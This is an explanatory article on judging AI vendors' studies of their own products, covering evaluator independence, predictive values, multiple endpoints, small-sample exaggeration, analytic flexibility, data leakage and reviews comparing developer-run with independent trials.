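# How to read vendors' studies of their own AI products

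## What a vendor-authored study is, and how to read its numbers

A vendor-authored study is one that a product's maker or seller runs, pays for or co-writes. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) products publish many of them. For example, a maker of hospital software reports how well its program detects an illness, or the developer of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, reports the model's scores on a set of test questions. These studies are usually the first public evidence about a product and sometimes the only evidence, so hospitals, employers and regulators making decisions about the product must also decide how far to believe its seller.

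Suppose a company sells software that reads hospital patients' records and raises an alarm when a patient seems to have a blood clot. In its brochure, the company writes, "our tool detects 80% of cases with 90% specificity," with a footnote to a study by its own staff. Claims like this are common. Even if the staff counted honestly, a buyer does not yet know whether the tool would produce the same figures in another hospital, or what those figures would mean for the patients there.

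When a vendor reports a result, the reader has to decide how much of it to believe. Buyers who accept every vendor's figure will pay for some products that do not work, but if they dismiss every figure, they will turn down some that do. They need to estimate roughly how much to lower each reported result before using it. For some studies, this discount should be close to zero.

### Degrees of vendor involvement

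How to read a study's results depends a lot on how much the vendor was involved. In the simplest case, the vendor runs the study itself. Its staff pick the patient records, define what counts as a detected clot, do the analysis and decide whether to publish, and each of those choices gives them a chance to report selectively or raise the result in other ways. In other cases, the vendor pays someone else to do the work, typically a university department or a research firm. These researchers may be scrupulous, but the vendor chose them, can choose others next time, and may have a contractual right to see the paper early.

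Vendors also write papers together with their customers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' notes for likely errors, in Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. Of the 18 authors, ten worked for Penda, seven for OpenAI, whose language model the program uses, and one for Nairobi County. Penda was not neutral, since it had designed AI Consult and had its own reasons to hope that it worked. But the physicians who graded the clinicians' decisions were independent, and a customer can supply records of what happened to real patients, which a vendor alone rarely has.

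Outsiders can run the whole test and still depend on the vendor for access. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before it came out. METR understood the review to cover confidential details only, and did not change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR told readers not to take the evaluation for "robust formal oversight". Such terms are normal for the most advanced models. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, outside evaluations typically happen because the developer opts in or because it commissions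 and pays for them, and either way the developer sets the terms. (All four authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they too have an interest in the matter.)

An independent evaluation is a test that people with no stake in the product design, run and publish without needing the vendor's approval. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. An academic who tests a model on free credits from its developer therefore has only partial control over the testing, since the developer can withdraw the credits. Many writers reduce the degrees of independence to three labels, which *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, gives as first-party (in-house), second-party (contracted) and third-party (independent). These labels are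 convenient, but none of them fits an unpaid evaluator working under a vendor's veto well.

In medicine, where researchers have counted, most studies of AI products are not fully independent of the vendor. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found 131 studies of approved AI products that analyse images of the eye. Only 50 were independent of the manufacturer; the manufacturer had paid for 14, and 80 had at least one author from the manufacturer. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) classed 45% of 421 recent papers as independent. Both reviews judged independence mainly by funding and authorship, so they could have counted a study as independent if the vendor didn't pay for it but supplied the data and set the conditions for using it.

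### Why the vendor's study comes first

The clot company has the software before any customer does, holds the records it used to build the software, and has a budget for proving that the software works. An outside researcher has to obtain all of these, often from the company. Hospitals do not wait for outside studies before they buy. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025. Of the hospitals with predictive tools like the clot alarm, 74% had at least some from the company that supplies their electronic patient records.

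Regulators often see more evidence than the public does. The European Union requires clinical evidence for each medical AI product but does not publish it, so journal papers are often all a hospital can consult, as Antonissen and colleagues point out. Of the 173 radiology products they examined, 34% had no journal paper.

Independent evidence may also never arrive, so for many products a buyer who refuses to read vendors' studies will have nothing to read. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for registered trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices, 32 of them with an industry sponsor, and only three that measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher,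 because the team found trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any that the summaries left out. They attribute the scarcity mostly to financial incentives. Most devices are cleared as "substantially equivalent" to an older device, investors reward that clearance more than proof of benefit, and insurers pay with or without that proof.

### Capability, performance in use, and benefit

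The company's 80% and 90% figures describe a capability. Given a set of stored records, the tool picks out most of those that belong to patients with clots. The figures don't measure performance in use on a ward, where an alarm may come too late, or so often that doctors stop looking at it. They also don't measure benefit, which means that fewer patients die or come to harm because the hospital bought the tool.

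Radiologists use a finer scale with six levels: technical feasibility, accuracy, doctors' diagnoses, treatment decisions, patients' health and costs for society. Antonissen and colleagues used it to sort the radiology papers. Of the newer papers, 57% measured how accurate the software was on its own, and only about 24% reached any of the top four levels.

Research on AI in Kenyan primary care covers all three kinds of claim. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. Panels of physicians rated the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. No patients took part, so it tested only capability. Korom and colleagues studied performance in use. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic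 errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. They also looked for benefit but did not find it. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients later said that they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. This result appears in the paper's introduction but not in its abstract. In June 2026, a randomised trial of the same tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, focused on benefit and found that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI assistance and 2.0% without.

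These results are compatible. Most people who visit a primary care clinic probably recover regardless of what the clinician writes down, so a real drop in errors may change few outcomes. The 16% describes errors, not patients' health.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the share of alarms that are correct

Sensitivity is the share of affected people a tool flags. Specificity is the share of unaffected people it does not flag. The clot tool has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it misses one clot in five and raises a false alarm for one in ten patients without a clot. A doctor who hears the alarm wants to know how likely it is that this patient has a clot. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. It depends on prevalence, which is how common the condition is among the people tested.

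Take 10,000 patients, of whom 2% have a clot. That makes 200 patients with clots, and the tool flags 160 of them. Among the 9,800 without clots it flags 10%, or 980. The doctors hear 1,140 alarms, of which 160 are correct: about 14%. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

The same tool gives very different results as prevalence changes:

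| Patients with a clot | Correct alarms per 10,000 patients | False alarms per 10,000 patients | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 | 995 | 4% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |

The last row matters because developers sometimes test on a collection in which half the cases are positive. The company could truthfully report from such a test that 89% of alarms were correct, but at a hospital with a prevalence of 2%, only 14% would be correct. Overall accuracy can also mislead. At 2% prevalence, the tool is correct for about 90% of patients, while a tool that never raised an alarm would be correct for 98%.

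Whether 14% is good enough depends on what follows an alarm. An alarm means the chance of a clot is 14% rather than 2%, which may well justify a quick ultrasound scan but would be a poor reason to start a risky treatment.

Many professionals get this wrong. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* illustrates a typical mistake with a screening test for prostate cancer. People learn that 86% of patients with the cancer test positive and conclude that a positive result almost certainly means cancer. In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, an online survey, only 68% of those who answered knew that the calculation needs the prevalence. Giving results as numbers of people instead of percentages helps. One health decision maker interviewed for *A qualitative study into the difficulties experienced by healthcare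 decision makers* said they always confused sensitivity and specificity, but understood the result immediately when it was given as the number of patients missed and the number treated unnecessarily.

### Scores, effect sizes and odds

Most tools of this kind produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a cut-off that somebody has chosen. A lower cut-off catches more clots but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that the tool scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the scores of patients with and without clots follow bell curves of equal width, the clot tool has an AUROC of about 0.93. The company could then also have advertised 90% sensitivity with 80% specificity, and at 2% prevalence only 8% of alarms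 would have been correct. The AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so a tool with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals vary. If doctors with the tool average 76 points on a test of diagnosis, doctors without it average 72, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.4, which means the average doctor with the tool scores higher than about 66% of the doctors without it.

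The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. Readers often mistake it for a ratio of chances, but the two are close only when the outcome is rare and can differ greatly when it is common. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives an odds ratio of 2.9 for results that favoured the sponsor, comparing industry-sponsored trials that had an industry author with those that had none. The results favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of the first group and 78.8% of the second, so favourable results were about 1.16 times as frequent in trials with an industry author.

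### Confidence intervals and statistical significance

Every such figure comes from a limited number of cases, and a confidence interval shows how much chance could have moved it. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a method that captures the true value in 95 studies out of 100. If the clot company's test included 50 patients with clots and the tool flagged 40, the interval around its 80% runs from roughly 67% to 89%. With 400 out of 500, it shrinks to between 76% and 83%. The interval narrows as the number of patients with clots grows, not the total number tested. At 2% prevalence, a test on 2,500 patients includes only 50 with clots. The interval accounts only for chance, so if the company tested on unusually easy cases, it will be just as narrow but too high.

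Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the product made no difference. In the 2026 Kenyan trial, the adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and since the interval includes 1, the result was not significant. The data fit a 45% cut in the odds of failure as well as a small increase, so the result doesn't show that the tool has no effect. Comparing adjusted figures with the raw ones also helps. In this trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, and the estimate favoured the tool only after adjustment.

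### Replication, external validation and preregistration

Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether the result is the same. It is most informative when the people repeating the study have nothing to gain from the outcome.

External validation tests a finished prediction model on people or sites that its builders did not use. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, contrast it with internal validation, which uses the same patient population as the development work and mainly shows whether the model has learned quirks of its own data. One successful external validation does not show that a model will work everywhere, because patients and record-keeping differ from place to place and change over time. Another paper is titled *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* for this reason.

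Preregistration is a public, dated record of a study's endpoints (the outcomes used to judge the product) and planned analysis, made before anyone knows the results. A buyer could use such a record to check whether the clot company chose its cut-off in advance or tried several and advertised the one that looked best.

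## How selective reporting, flexible endpoints and small samples raise a result

A company can try several cut-offs and advertise the best one without lying. Its staff may have counted every patient correctly and had a good reason for each choice, and the next study may still fall short of their number. Much of this is due to chance. Any measurement is somewhat too high or too low, and if people report the high results more often than the low ones, the results readers see are too high on average. A few other choices, such as what to compare the product with, raise a result regardless of chance.

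### Several endpoints

Suppose the clot company runs a trial in which its tool checks the records of half the patients, and suppose the tool makes no difference at all. If the staff measure one endpoint, such as deaths, they still have a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If they also measure length of stay, transfers to intensive care, readmissions and time to treatment, each of these brings its own 5% chance. One endpoint shows nothing with probability 0.95, and k independent endpoints all show nothing with probability 0.95^k. So

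chance of at least one significant result = 1 − 0.95^k.

If a product has no effect and each endpoint is tested independently at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% with five endpoints and 64% with 20. A company that tests five endpoints on each of four kinds of ward already makes 20 comparisons.

The formula counts differences in both directions, though, and a vendor would advertise only those that favour the product. The chance of at least one of these is 1 − 0.975^k, or 12% for five endpoints and 40% for 20. Endpoints are rarely independent, because a patient who goes to intensive care usually stays longer as well. Bishop (2023), in *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies*, considers six outcomes. If they are unrelated, at least one comes out falsely positive 26.5% of the time. If every pair has a correlation of 0.8, the six count as about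 2.8 separate tests, which lowers the chance to roughly 13%. But at a correlation of 0.4 they still count as 5.2, so moderate overlap between endpoints lowers the chance only slightly.

The best-known remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of endpoints. With six endpoints, each must pass a threshold of about 0.8%, which is stricter than necessary when the endpoints overlap. Many researchers, not only those at software vendors, apply no correction. Bishop cites a review of 209 trials in neurology and psychiatry, 60 of which reported more than one primary outcome (the outcome meant to decide whether a trial succeeded). In 45 of the 60, the researchers made no adjustment. *The analysis and reporting of multiple outcomes in mental health trials* reports the same for more than three quarters of the 29 trials that clearly stated several primary outcomes.

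The FDA's draft guidance, quoted in Brennan's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2017), warned companies that testing two independent endpoints raises the false-positive rate to about 10%. The final version, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), repeats the general warning, but it covers drugs and biological products, not software.

A study can reasonably measure many endpoints. In Bishop's simulations, testing several moderately correlated outcomes with a proper correction gave more power to detect a real effect than testing one outcome. A vendor that reports all five endpoints, with a correction, gives the reader more information than a vendor that reports one. Reporting one endpoint is misleading when the reader doesn't know that the study measured five.

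### Small samples

A small sample can turn a slight benefit into a large reported one. Suppose the company also tests whether its tool improves doctors' diagnoses, and the tool really raises their average score by one point on a test with a standard deviation of 10. The true effect size is 0.10. With 50 doctors in each group, the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is about 0.20. To be significant, a positive estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, or about 0.39.

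A trial of this size can therefore show a significant benefit only if chance raises the estimate to at least about four times the true effect. If doctors with the tool average 76 points and doctors without it average 72, the difference is just large enough for the company to report a significant benefit, even though the trial and the calculations were done honestly.

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this a Type M (magnitude) error. They measure it by an exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The reader takes the standard error from the study and a plausible true effect from another source, and their short program simulates many repeats of the study and keeps only the significant ones. For a true effect of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.20, about 8% of repeats reach significance, and their average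 size is 4.8 times the true effect. About one in eleven of these significant repeats has the wrong sign, which Gelman and Carlin call a Type S error, and would make a helpful tool look harmful.

The exaggeration fades as the trial grows:

| Doctors in each group | Standard error | Chance of a significant result | Average overstatement if significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 8% | 4.8 times |
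| 200 | 0.10 | 17% | 2.5 times |
| 800 | 0.05 | 52% | 1.4 times |
| 1,570 | 0.036 | 80% | 1.12 times |

Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect being measured. Gelman and Carlin give the example of a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and the others 48%. Earlier research on the sex ratio had mostly found differences of about one percentage point, and Gelman and Carlin expected a much smaller one here. If the true difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from this survey would overstate its size by a factor of eight on average, and would point in the wrong direction 19% of the time.

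Small samples raise a result only when combined with selective reporting. If the clot company had promised to publish its trial of 100 doctors whatever the result, the estimate would be imprecise but as likely to be too low as too high, and a reader would be wrong to cut it by three quarters. Gelman and Carlin's calculation applies only to estimates that had to be statistically significant to be reported.

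The calculation also depends heavily on the assumed true effect, and for a new AI product there may be little evidence to base that on. Gelman and Carlin advise trying a range of plausible values and warn against using the study's own estimate, since an inflated estimate makes a weak study look adequate. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, later admitted that he would not typically use these tools himself, because he does not want to summarise evidence by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by a similar remark, given how firmly the 2014 paper recommends the calculation. The dispute matters less to readers of vendors' studies, because as long as companies and journals treat significance as a condition for announcing a result, the announced effects will be too large.

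### The best of several versions

Developers of language models usually need a high score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) rather than a statistically significant result. Picking the highest of several scores inflates the reported result in much the same way as waiting for a significant one.

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which would answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error of a score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points, so some versions will score around 55% and others around 65%. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best version will score about 67.5% on average. The developer can publish that score, correctly measured, even though the model is no better than the other nine. The expected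 best score is 62.8% with two versions and 72.3% with 100. A developer benefits from the same effect when it tests many versions privately before entering one on a public leaderboard.

The 67.5% assumes that the ten versions' errors are independent, which they would not be if all ten answered the same 100 questions, because versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, all ten scores rise together. Picking the highest score exploits only the luck that differs between versions. If half of the variance in the scores is shared, the expected best score falls to about 65.3%, and if 80% is shared, to about 63.4%. If all ten versions give identical answers, picking the best gains nothing. For the same reason, Bishop's six correlated outcomes count as fewer than six tests.

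Versions of a real product differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the true accuracies of the ten were spread around 60% with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, the same as that of the chance errors, the winner would score about 70.7% on average and have a true accuracy of about 65.3%. Half of its lead would be real, and estimating its accuracy at 60% would be as wrong as accepting the 70.7%. The developer can get an unbiased estimate by testing the winner on 100 questions that weren't used to choose it.

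### Choices made after seeing the data

A reader could at least count endpoints and versions, but researchers also make many smaller decisions, such as when to stop collecting data, which patients to leave out, which groups to merge and what to adjust for. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, call these "researcher degrees of freedom" and simulated their effect on the 5% false-positive rate.

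"False-Positive Psychology" (2011) simulated random data for two groups of 20 observations each, with no true difference between them. It generated 15,000 such samples for each scenario, analysed each one in the several ways a researcher might, and counted how often at least one analysis came out significant.

| What the simulated researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes; test each one and their average | 9.5% |
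| Test after 20 observations per group; if not significant, add 10 and test again | 7.7% |
| Test with and without an adjustment for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions; compare any two, or test for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
| The first two together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Each of these practices does moderate damage alone, but the damage adds up fast when they are combined. "False-Positive Psychology" (2011) simulated the effect of repeated testing by itself. A researcher who starts with ten observations per group, tests after each additional one and stops at the first significant result, or at 50, will find an effect that does not exist 22% of the time.

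Simmons and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a real experiment that had an absurd result. Students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who heard another song, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers then disclosed that the experiment had included 34 students and three songs, though they had first reported only 20 students and two songs. They had also asked about a dozen questions, looked at the results after roughly every ten participants, and adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the difference shrank to less than a year, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time.

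Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that none of this has to involve cheating. In their view, most researchers run one justifiable analysis but would have run a different, equally justifiable one if the data had come out differently. The 5% guarantee holds only for a procedure fixed beforehand, so it fails here even though nobody ran a second test. One of their examples is a study of men's upper-body strength and their views on redistributing wealth. With the original questionnaire, the predicted pattern was not significant among the American participants. The researchers noticed that two of the questions worked badly in the United States, removed them, and the pattern became significant. Gelman and Loken agree that removing bad questions is sensible, but the researchers probably would not have looked for them if the first result had been the one they hoped for.

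The clot company's analyst could easily do the same. If the tool performed badly one week, the analyst might find that a network fault had delayed some of the alarms and drop that week. In a week with surprisingly good results, the analyst would probably not notice a network fault. The analyst could still truthfully report running one test.

Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), a post on a blog about the reliability of psychological research, points out that the 61% requires all four practices in every study. The blogger considers such massive manipulation fraud and argues that the figure is of little use for judging researchers who bend the rules slightly. This criticism seems fair. The rows for single practices are a better guide to an honest team's false-positive rate, though Simmons and colleagues also left out several common practices, such as excluding some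 participants or choosing among more than two outcomes. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) simulates a much longer list of such strategies, and anyone can rerun the simulations with their own sample size in their app, *Gazing into the Abyss of p-Hacking*.

Others doubt that such practices explain most of the findings that later fail, as the title of *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* indicates. Flexible analysis does much more harm in a field where most products don't work. Imagine 100 companies that each run one trial, with an 80% chance of a significant win if the product works. If it doesn't, the chance of a win is 2.5% under strict analysis and, say, 15% under flexible analysis. If half of the products work, flexible analysis yields 40 genuine wins and seven or eight false ones, so about 84% of the wins are genuine, against 97% under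 strict analysis. If only ten of the products work, the share falls to 37%, against 78%. The arithmetic is the same as in the clot alarm example, with working products in place of patients with clots.

### Unpublished studies

Even a full account of one study leaves out the studies that the company never published, a limit that Simmons and colleagues concede in their own proposals for fuller disclosure. Leaving those studies out can inflate the published result even if the company analyses every study correctly. Suppose a company runs ten trials of the tool that improves doctors' scores by 0.10, with 50 doctors in each group. It has a 53% chance of at least one significant win. If it publishes only significant wins, the reader sees an effect of about 0.48 on average, while the average of all ten trials would have been close to 0.10.

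If a product has no effect, a company would need to run about 40 studies for each significant result in its favour, because only one study in 20 reaches significance by chance and half of those point the wrong way. Replication Index's *Smart P-Hackers Have File-Drawers and Are Not Detected by Left-Skewed P-Curves* (2021) gives the calculation. Hardly any company will pay for 40 randomised trials and bury 39, so a large, well-run trial with a clear result is unlikely to have been picked from many unpublished failures. But a test on stored records or benchmark questions may take only an afternoon, and a company can run it without anyone outside knowing. Flexible analysis also reduces the number of studies needed. If it gives a useless product a 15% chance of a favourable result, the company needs only about seven.

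### Comparators, test cases and leaked data

The remaining problems don't depend on luck, so a company could repeat the study many times and get the same inflated figure each time.

A vendor can make its product look better by comparing it with a weak alternative. Suppose an AI tool finds 80% of blood clots, doctors without any aid find 60%, and doctors with a free one-page checklist find 77%. The company can report a gain of 20 percentage points over unaided doctors or three over doctors with the checklist, and both are true. A hospital that already uses the checklist would gain only three points. A developer can also compare its new language model with a rival's old one, or allow its own model several attempts at each question and the rival's only one.

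The choice of test cases can also raise a result. Among 200 patients with clots, 140 might have clear signs and 60 might be borderline. If the tool catches 126 of the clear cases and 34 of the borderline ones, its sensitivity is 80%. A team that leaves out the borderline patients, perhaps because the doctors could not agree on the diagnosis, will report 90%. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a real example, in which researchers using machine learning (programs that learn from examples) to diagnose autism excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

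Kapoor and Narayanan count this as a form of data leakage. Leakage means that something in the data makes a model look better at its task than it will be in use. In the plainest form, developers test a model on examples that it has already learned from. They distinguish eight types, which fall into three groups:

- The developers do not keep training and test data apart. They may have no separate test set, or have the same record in both sets, or use all the data to decide which variables the model should look at.
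- The model uses information that it should not have. In one study, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs against high blood pressure. The clot tool would have the same flaw if it relied on prescriptions for blood thinners, which doctors write once they already suspect a clot.
- The test data do not match the claim. They may come from the same patients as the training data, from an earlier period, or from an unrepresentative selection like the one in the autism study.

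Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields in which other researchers had found such errors, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals don't show how common the errors are, because they include only fields in which somebody looked for errors and found them. Among reviews that reported how many papers they checked, the share with errors ranged from 18 of 122 in a review of neuroimaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. Most reviewers read the papers but not the code, so they will have missed some cases.

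Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies that predict civil wars. In these studies, complex machine-learning models had seemed to beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, by a wide margin. They found leakage in every paper that reported such an advantage, and nobody could have spotted it by reading the papers. Once they corrected it, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

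The survey covers scientific papers, written mostly by people with no product to sell, so leakage is poor evidence of bad faith. Vendors may even have a better chance of discovering it. Kapoor and Narayanan note that engineers commonly look for leakage by putting a model to limited use and seeing how it performs. A company with customers can do this, though it may already have published its brochure by then.

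The usual worry with language models is that their training text contained the test questions and answers. If 20 of 100 questions leaked this way, a model that gets all 20 right and 60% of the other 80 scores 68%. With no leak, the best of ten versions that each average 60% would score about the same by luck.

### Exploration and confirmation

A developer might reply that most of this is ordinary product development. Nobody gets a clot alarm right at the first attempt, so the staff try dozens of versions, drop variables, move the cut-off, notice that the tool helps on surgical wards and not elsewhere, and keep what works. A company that stuck to its first idea to satisfy statisticians would sell a worse product.

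As an account of development this is correct, and Simmons and colleagues accept it. They want researchers to explore, provided they either say they were exploring or repeat the winning analysis, unchanged, on new data. The mistake is to report a score from the search as if it came from a test. Pu and Kay (2018), in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, recall that the statistician John Tukey, who strongly advocated exploring data, called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmatory. The FDA makes the same distinction in the draft guidance that Brennan quotes. Searching a failed trial for a better endpoint may suggest what to test next, but it does not give a definitive answer.

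Makers of AI products can often confirm a finding easily. If the clot company has 10,000 stored records, its staff can use half of them to try out as many cut-offs as they like, settle on one, and report how it does on the other half. The confidence interval will be about 40% wider than the full set would have given, but a reader has no reason to lower the figure because of the search, even if the staff tried 500 versions. The reader may still need to lower it because all 10,000 records come from the same hospitals.

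### What a larger sample cures

Buyers often take a large study as a sign of a trustworthy one. It does help with small-sample exaggeration and with picking the best of several versions, because both feed on chance errors, which shrink as the sample grows. Here are the earlier examples again with 100 times as much data:

| Situation | Original study | 100 times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Significant result, true effect size 0.10 | 4.8 times too large | About right |
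| Best of ten equal versions, true accuracy 60% | 67.5% | 60.8% |
| Five independent endpoints, no true effect | 23% chance of a significant result | 23% |
| Borderline patients left out, true sensitivity 80% | 90% | 90% |
| One question in five leaked, true accuracy 60% | 68% | 68% |

The chance of a false win, 1 − 0.95^k, does not depend on sample size, so a huge trial with five endpoints is as likely to yield one as a tiny trial. But the false win will be much smaller in the huge trial. With 50 doctors in each group, the effect size must be at least 0.39 to be significant, but with 5,000 in each group it only has to be 0.04. Spare endpoints or flexible analysis in a very large study will therefore do little to mislead a buyer who looks at the size of the effect and ignores its significance. Gelman and Loken similarly write that they would not consider multiple comparisons a huge problem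 when samples are large, measurements are precise and real differences are large.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote a 2012 article that cited their work as a reason to avoid "an unnecessarily large sample" that could have produced a false positive. But the false-positive rate rises when researchers check the results along the way and stop when they look good, not when they simply collect more data. Even then, a larger starting sample helped in the 2011 simulations, where the false-positive rate was 22% when the researcher began with ten observations per group and 16% with 20.

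When a study has a weak comparator, easy test cases or leaked data, more of the same data can make the result more misleading. The model with the leaked questions has a true accuracy of 60%. Its score of 68% on 100 questions has a 95% interval from about 59% to 77%, which includes the true figure. If it scores 68% on 10,000 questions, with the same share leaked, the interval runs from about 67% to 69%, and the true figure is far below it.

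## Reviews that compare developers' studies with independent ones

Selective reporting, extra endpoints and weak comparators can raise a result, but simulations cannot show by how much in practice. Reviewers estimate this by gathering many studies of similar products and comparing those the developers took part in with those they did not. The average gap is called the developer effect, or in some papers an authorship effect or an allegiance effect. The best-known comparisons cover products older than today's AI: programs that remind doctors of overdue tests, scoring tools that predict violence, and programmes for teaching reading and mathematics.

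### Computer advice for doctors

Clinical decision support systems are programs that advise doctors or nurses about an individual patient, for example by suggesting a dose of a blood thinner or pointing out that a vaccination is due. The clot alarm is one of these systems. Garg, Adhikari and colleagues (2005) collected 100 controlled trials of such systems, dating from 1973 to 2004, in *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance*. In 72 of the trials, the software's developers were also among the authors.

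A trial counted as a success if at least half of its measured outcomes improved significantly. On measures of what clinicians did, such as ordering a recommended test, 51 of 69 trials by developers succeeded (74%), compared with 5 of 18 by outsiders (28%). The odds ratio is 6.7, but developers' trials succeeded only about 2.7 times as often.

The outsiders' 28% success rate comes from only eighteen trials, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 12% to 51%. The comparison also leaves out ten trials, six of them successful, but even if outsiders had run all ten, their success rate would rise only to 39%. Trial quality does not seem to explain the gap either, since the odds ratio was still 6.6 after Garg and colleagues adjusted for quality.

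Eight years later, Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues repeated the exercise on 162 randomised trials in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*. They found that the odds of success were 4.35 times as high when developers did the evaluating (interval 1.66 to 11.44), after adjusting for other features of the systems. Authorship was clear in 150 trials. Before adjustment, the published percentages and interval work out to 76 successes in 121 developers' trials (63%) and 8 in 29 outsiders' trials (28%).

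The second review adds less evidence than it seems to. It shares three authors with the first and probably many trials, since both cover trials going back to the 1970s. Roshanov and colleagues chose their six main factors in advance and included the developers' role because of the earlier finding, so they were testing a stated hypothesis. But both teams defined success by statistical significance, regardless of the size of the improvement. If developers ran larger trials than outsiders, they would have had more successful trials even if their systems were no better.

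Most of these developers were not companies. Only 21% of the systems whose status was known were commercial products, and commercial systems succeeded about as often as the rest. Many came from university hospitals that built their own software, and one hospital in Indianapolis supplied 16 of the 162 trials. The developer effect therefore appears even where researchers had reputations at stake but little to sell. These trials can't show whether it is larger or smaller for commercial vendors.

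What a trial measured mattered at least as much as who ran it. In the six reviews that supplied the 162 trials, 52–64% of trials improved the process of care, but only 15–31% of those that measured patients' health improved it, and these usually measured stand-ins such as blood pressure. In the 2005 review, 7 of 52 trials (13%) improved a patient outcome. Garg and colleagues note that most trials were too small to detect such improvements, so the low figure does not show that the systems were useless to patients. A buyer who sees a vendor report success should check what the study measured before checking who wrote it.

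### Tools that predict violence

Prisons, courts and psychiatric hospitals use scoring tools to judge how likely someone is to offend again. The tools' designers can earn money from manuals, training courses and expert testimony. Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini pooled studies of three such tools in *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments* (2008). They measured accuracy by the correlation between people's scores and their later offending, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. It averaged 0.37 in the designers' own studies and 0.28 in independent ones. The gap remained when the reviewers left out the studies in which the designers had first validated each tool.

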